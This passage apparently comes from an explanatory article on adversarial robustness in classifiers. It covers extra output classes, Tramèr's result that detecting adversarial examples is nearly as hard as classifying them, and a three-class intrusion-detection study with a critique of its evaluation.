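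Extra classes can still change which boundary the network learns, for example by making the last layer more flexible. In the earlier example, with red points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a blue point at (0, 0.4), a straight line can protect all three points only up to a radius of 0.2. Suppose red instead has two classes, with scores $x_1 - 0.5$ and $-x_1 - 0.5$, and blue has a constant score of 0. Merging the two red classes then makes every point with $x_1 > 0.5$ or $x_1 < -0.5$ red, which protects all three points up to a radius of 0.5. The second red class helps because the red points lie in two places, and it would help even without perturbed examples. A deep network can already form such regions in its earlier layers, so it probably gains much less from extra classes.

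Separate classes also change the loss, because the network must now tell clean cats from perturbed ones, even though merging later discards that distinction. This rewards the network for detecting traces of the training attack. If ten-step PGD leaves a recognisable pattern on cats, the network can learn to classify images with that pattern as perturbed cats without moving the boundary between cats and dogs. Another attack may leave a different pattern and still fool the network. This would explain why the version of DUCAT with fully separate labels did well against PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for the collapse of one-step training, which uses the original labels, so the mechanism does not require separate classes.

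### Rejecting perturbed inputs instead

A system can reject inputs it classifies as perturbed instead of merging the extra classes. Detecting a perturbation looks easier than recovering the right class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten early detection methods, many of which failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Rejection changes what robustness requires. The model must classify the clean image correctly, but for every other point in the ball it may either give the right class or reject the input. Suppose cats lie at 0 on a line and dogs at 10. A classifier with its boundary at 5 protects both up to a perturbation budget of 5. A detector that accepts only inputs within 0.5 of either point rejects everything between them, so an attacker has to move a cat by 9.5 before the system calls it a dog. This almost doubles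 the possible budget. Merging the rejected zone into the two classes brings the limit back to 5.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this factor of two is all that detection can gain in general. From any detector that is robust at a budget of ε, one can build a classifier that is equally robust at ε/2. Given a perturbed input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

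1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, use its answer.
2. If not, search the ball of radius ε/2 around $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

Let $x$ be a clean image on which the detector is robust up to ε, and let $\hat{x}$ be at most ε/2 from it. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$, so if the detector accepts it, it also gives the right class. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

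Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. Neither construction is practical, because searching a whole ball is too slow for a neural network. But the search happens only when the model makes a prediction and needs no extra training data, so limits on accuracy and data carry over to detectors at twice the budget. On Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, a detector with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy if the budget is at least 4η, where η is the strength of the weak features. For a classifier, the same limit starts at 2η. (Tramèr's text halves the budget here, but the theorem implies doubling it.)

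Tramèr uses the result to check published claims. A detector for CIFAR-10 reported 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that budget. Of 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One of these, by Grosse and colleagues, adds an extra output for adversarial examples to the network. Its claimed robust accuracy of at least 98% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5 implies a classifier with 98% at 0.25, where the best classifier reached 94%. A slow classifier with such accuracy may be possible, but Tramèr thinks the claims are more likely to be wrong, mainly because most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks. Certified methods, whose figures are proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified detector had 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at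 4/255.

### A third class for network traffic

In some applications, the system doesn't need to recover the original class. Intrusion detection systems look for malicious network traffic, which attackers try to disguise as normal. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, trained such systems with three classes: normal, attack, and adversarial. The adversarial class holds malicious traffic altered to avoid detection. Confusing the last two classes does little harm because both should raise an alarm, and an attacker evades detection only if the system predicts "normal".

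Alatawi generated altered traffic with eight attack methods, including FGSM and PGD. On average, this traffic fooled models without adversarial training 56% of the time (the abstract gives 41%) and adversarially trained models with the third class 25% of the time. An adversarially trained ensemble of decision trees lowered the rate to 3%. The ensemble did worst against an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs, which succeeded 27% of the time.

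These results are much better than those on images, but the test was also much easier. Alatawi computed every perturbation on a separate neural network and tried it on the other models, so no attack adapted to the ensemble. The training and test sets used the same eight attack methods. A second classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which method had produced a perturbation, so the attacks leave clear traces, and the "adversarial" class may have learned to recognise those traces instead of the underlying malicious traffic. Alatawi also changed numerical summaries of the traffic directly, and real network packets might not be able to produce all of the resulting values.

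The experiment doesn't show whether the third class helped, because all the adversarially trained models had it. It needed a control model trained on the same altered traffic with the original "attack" label.
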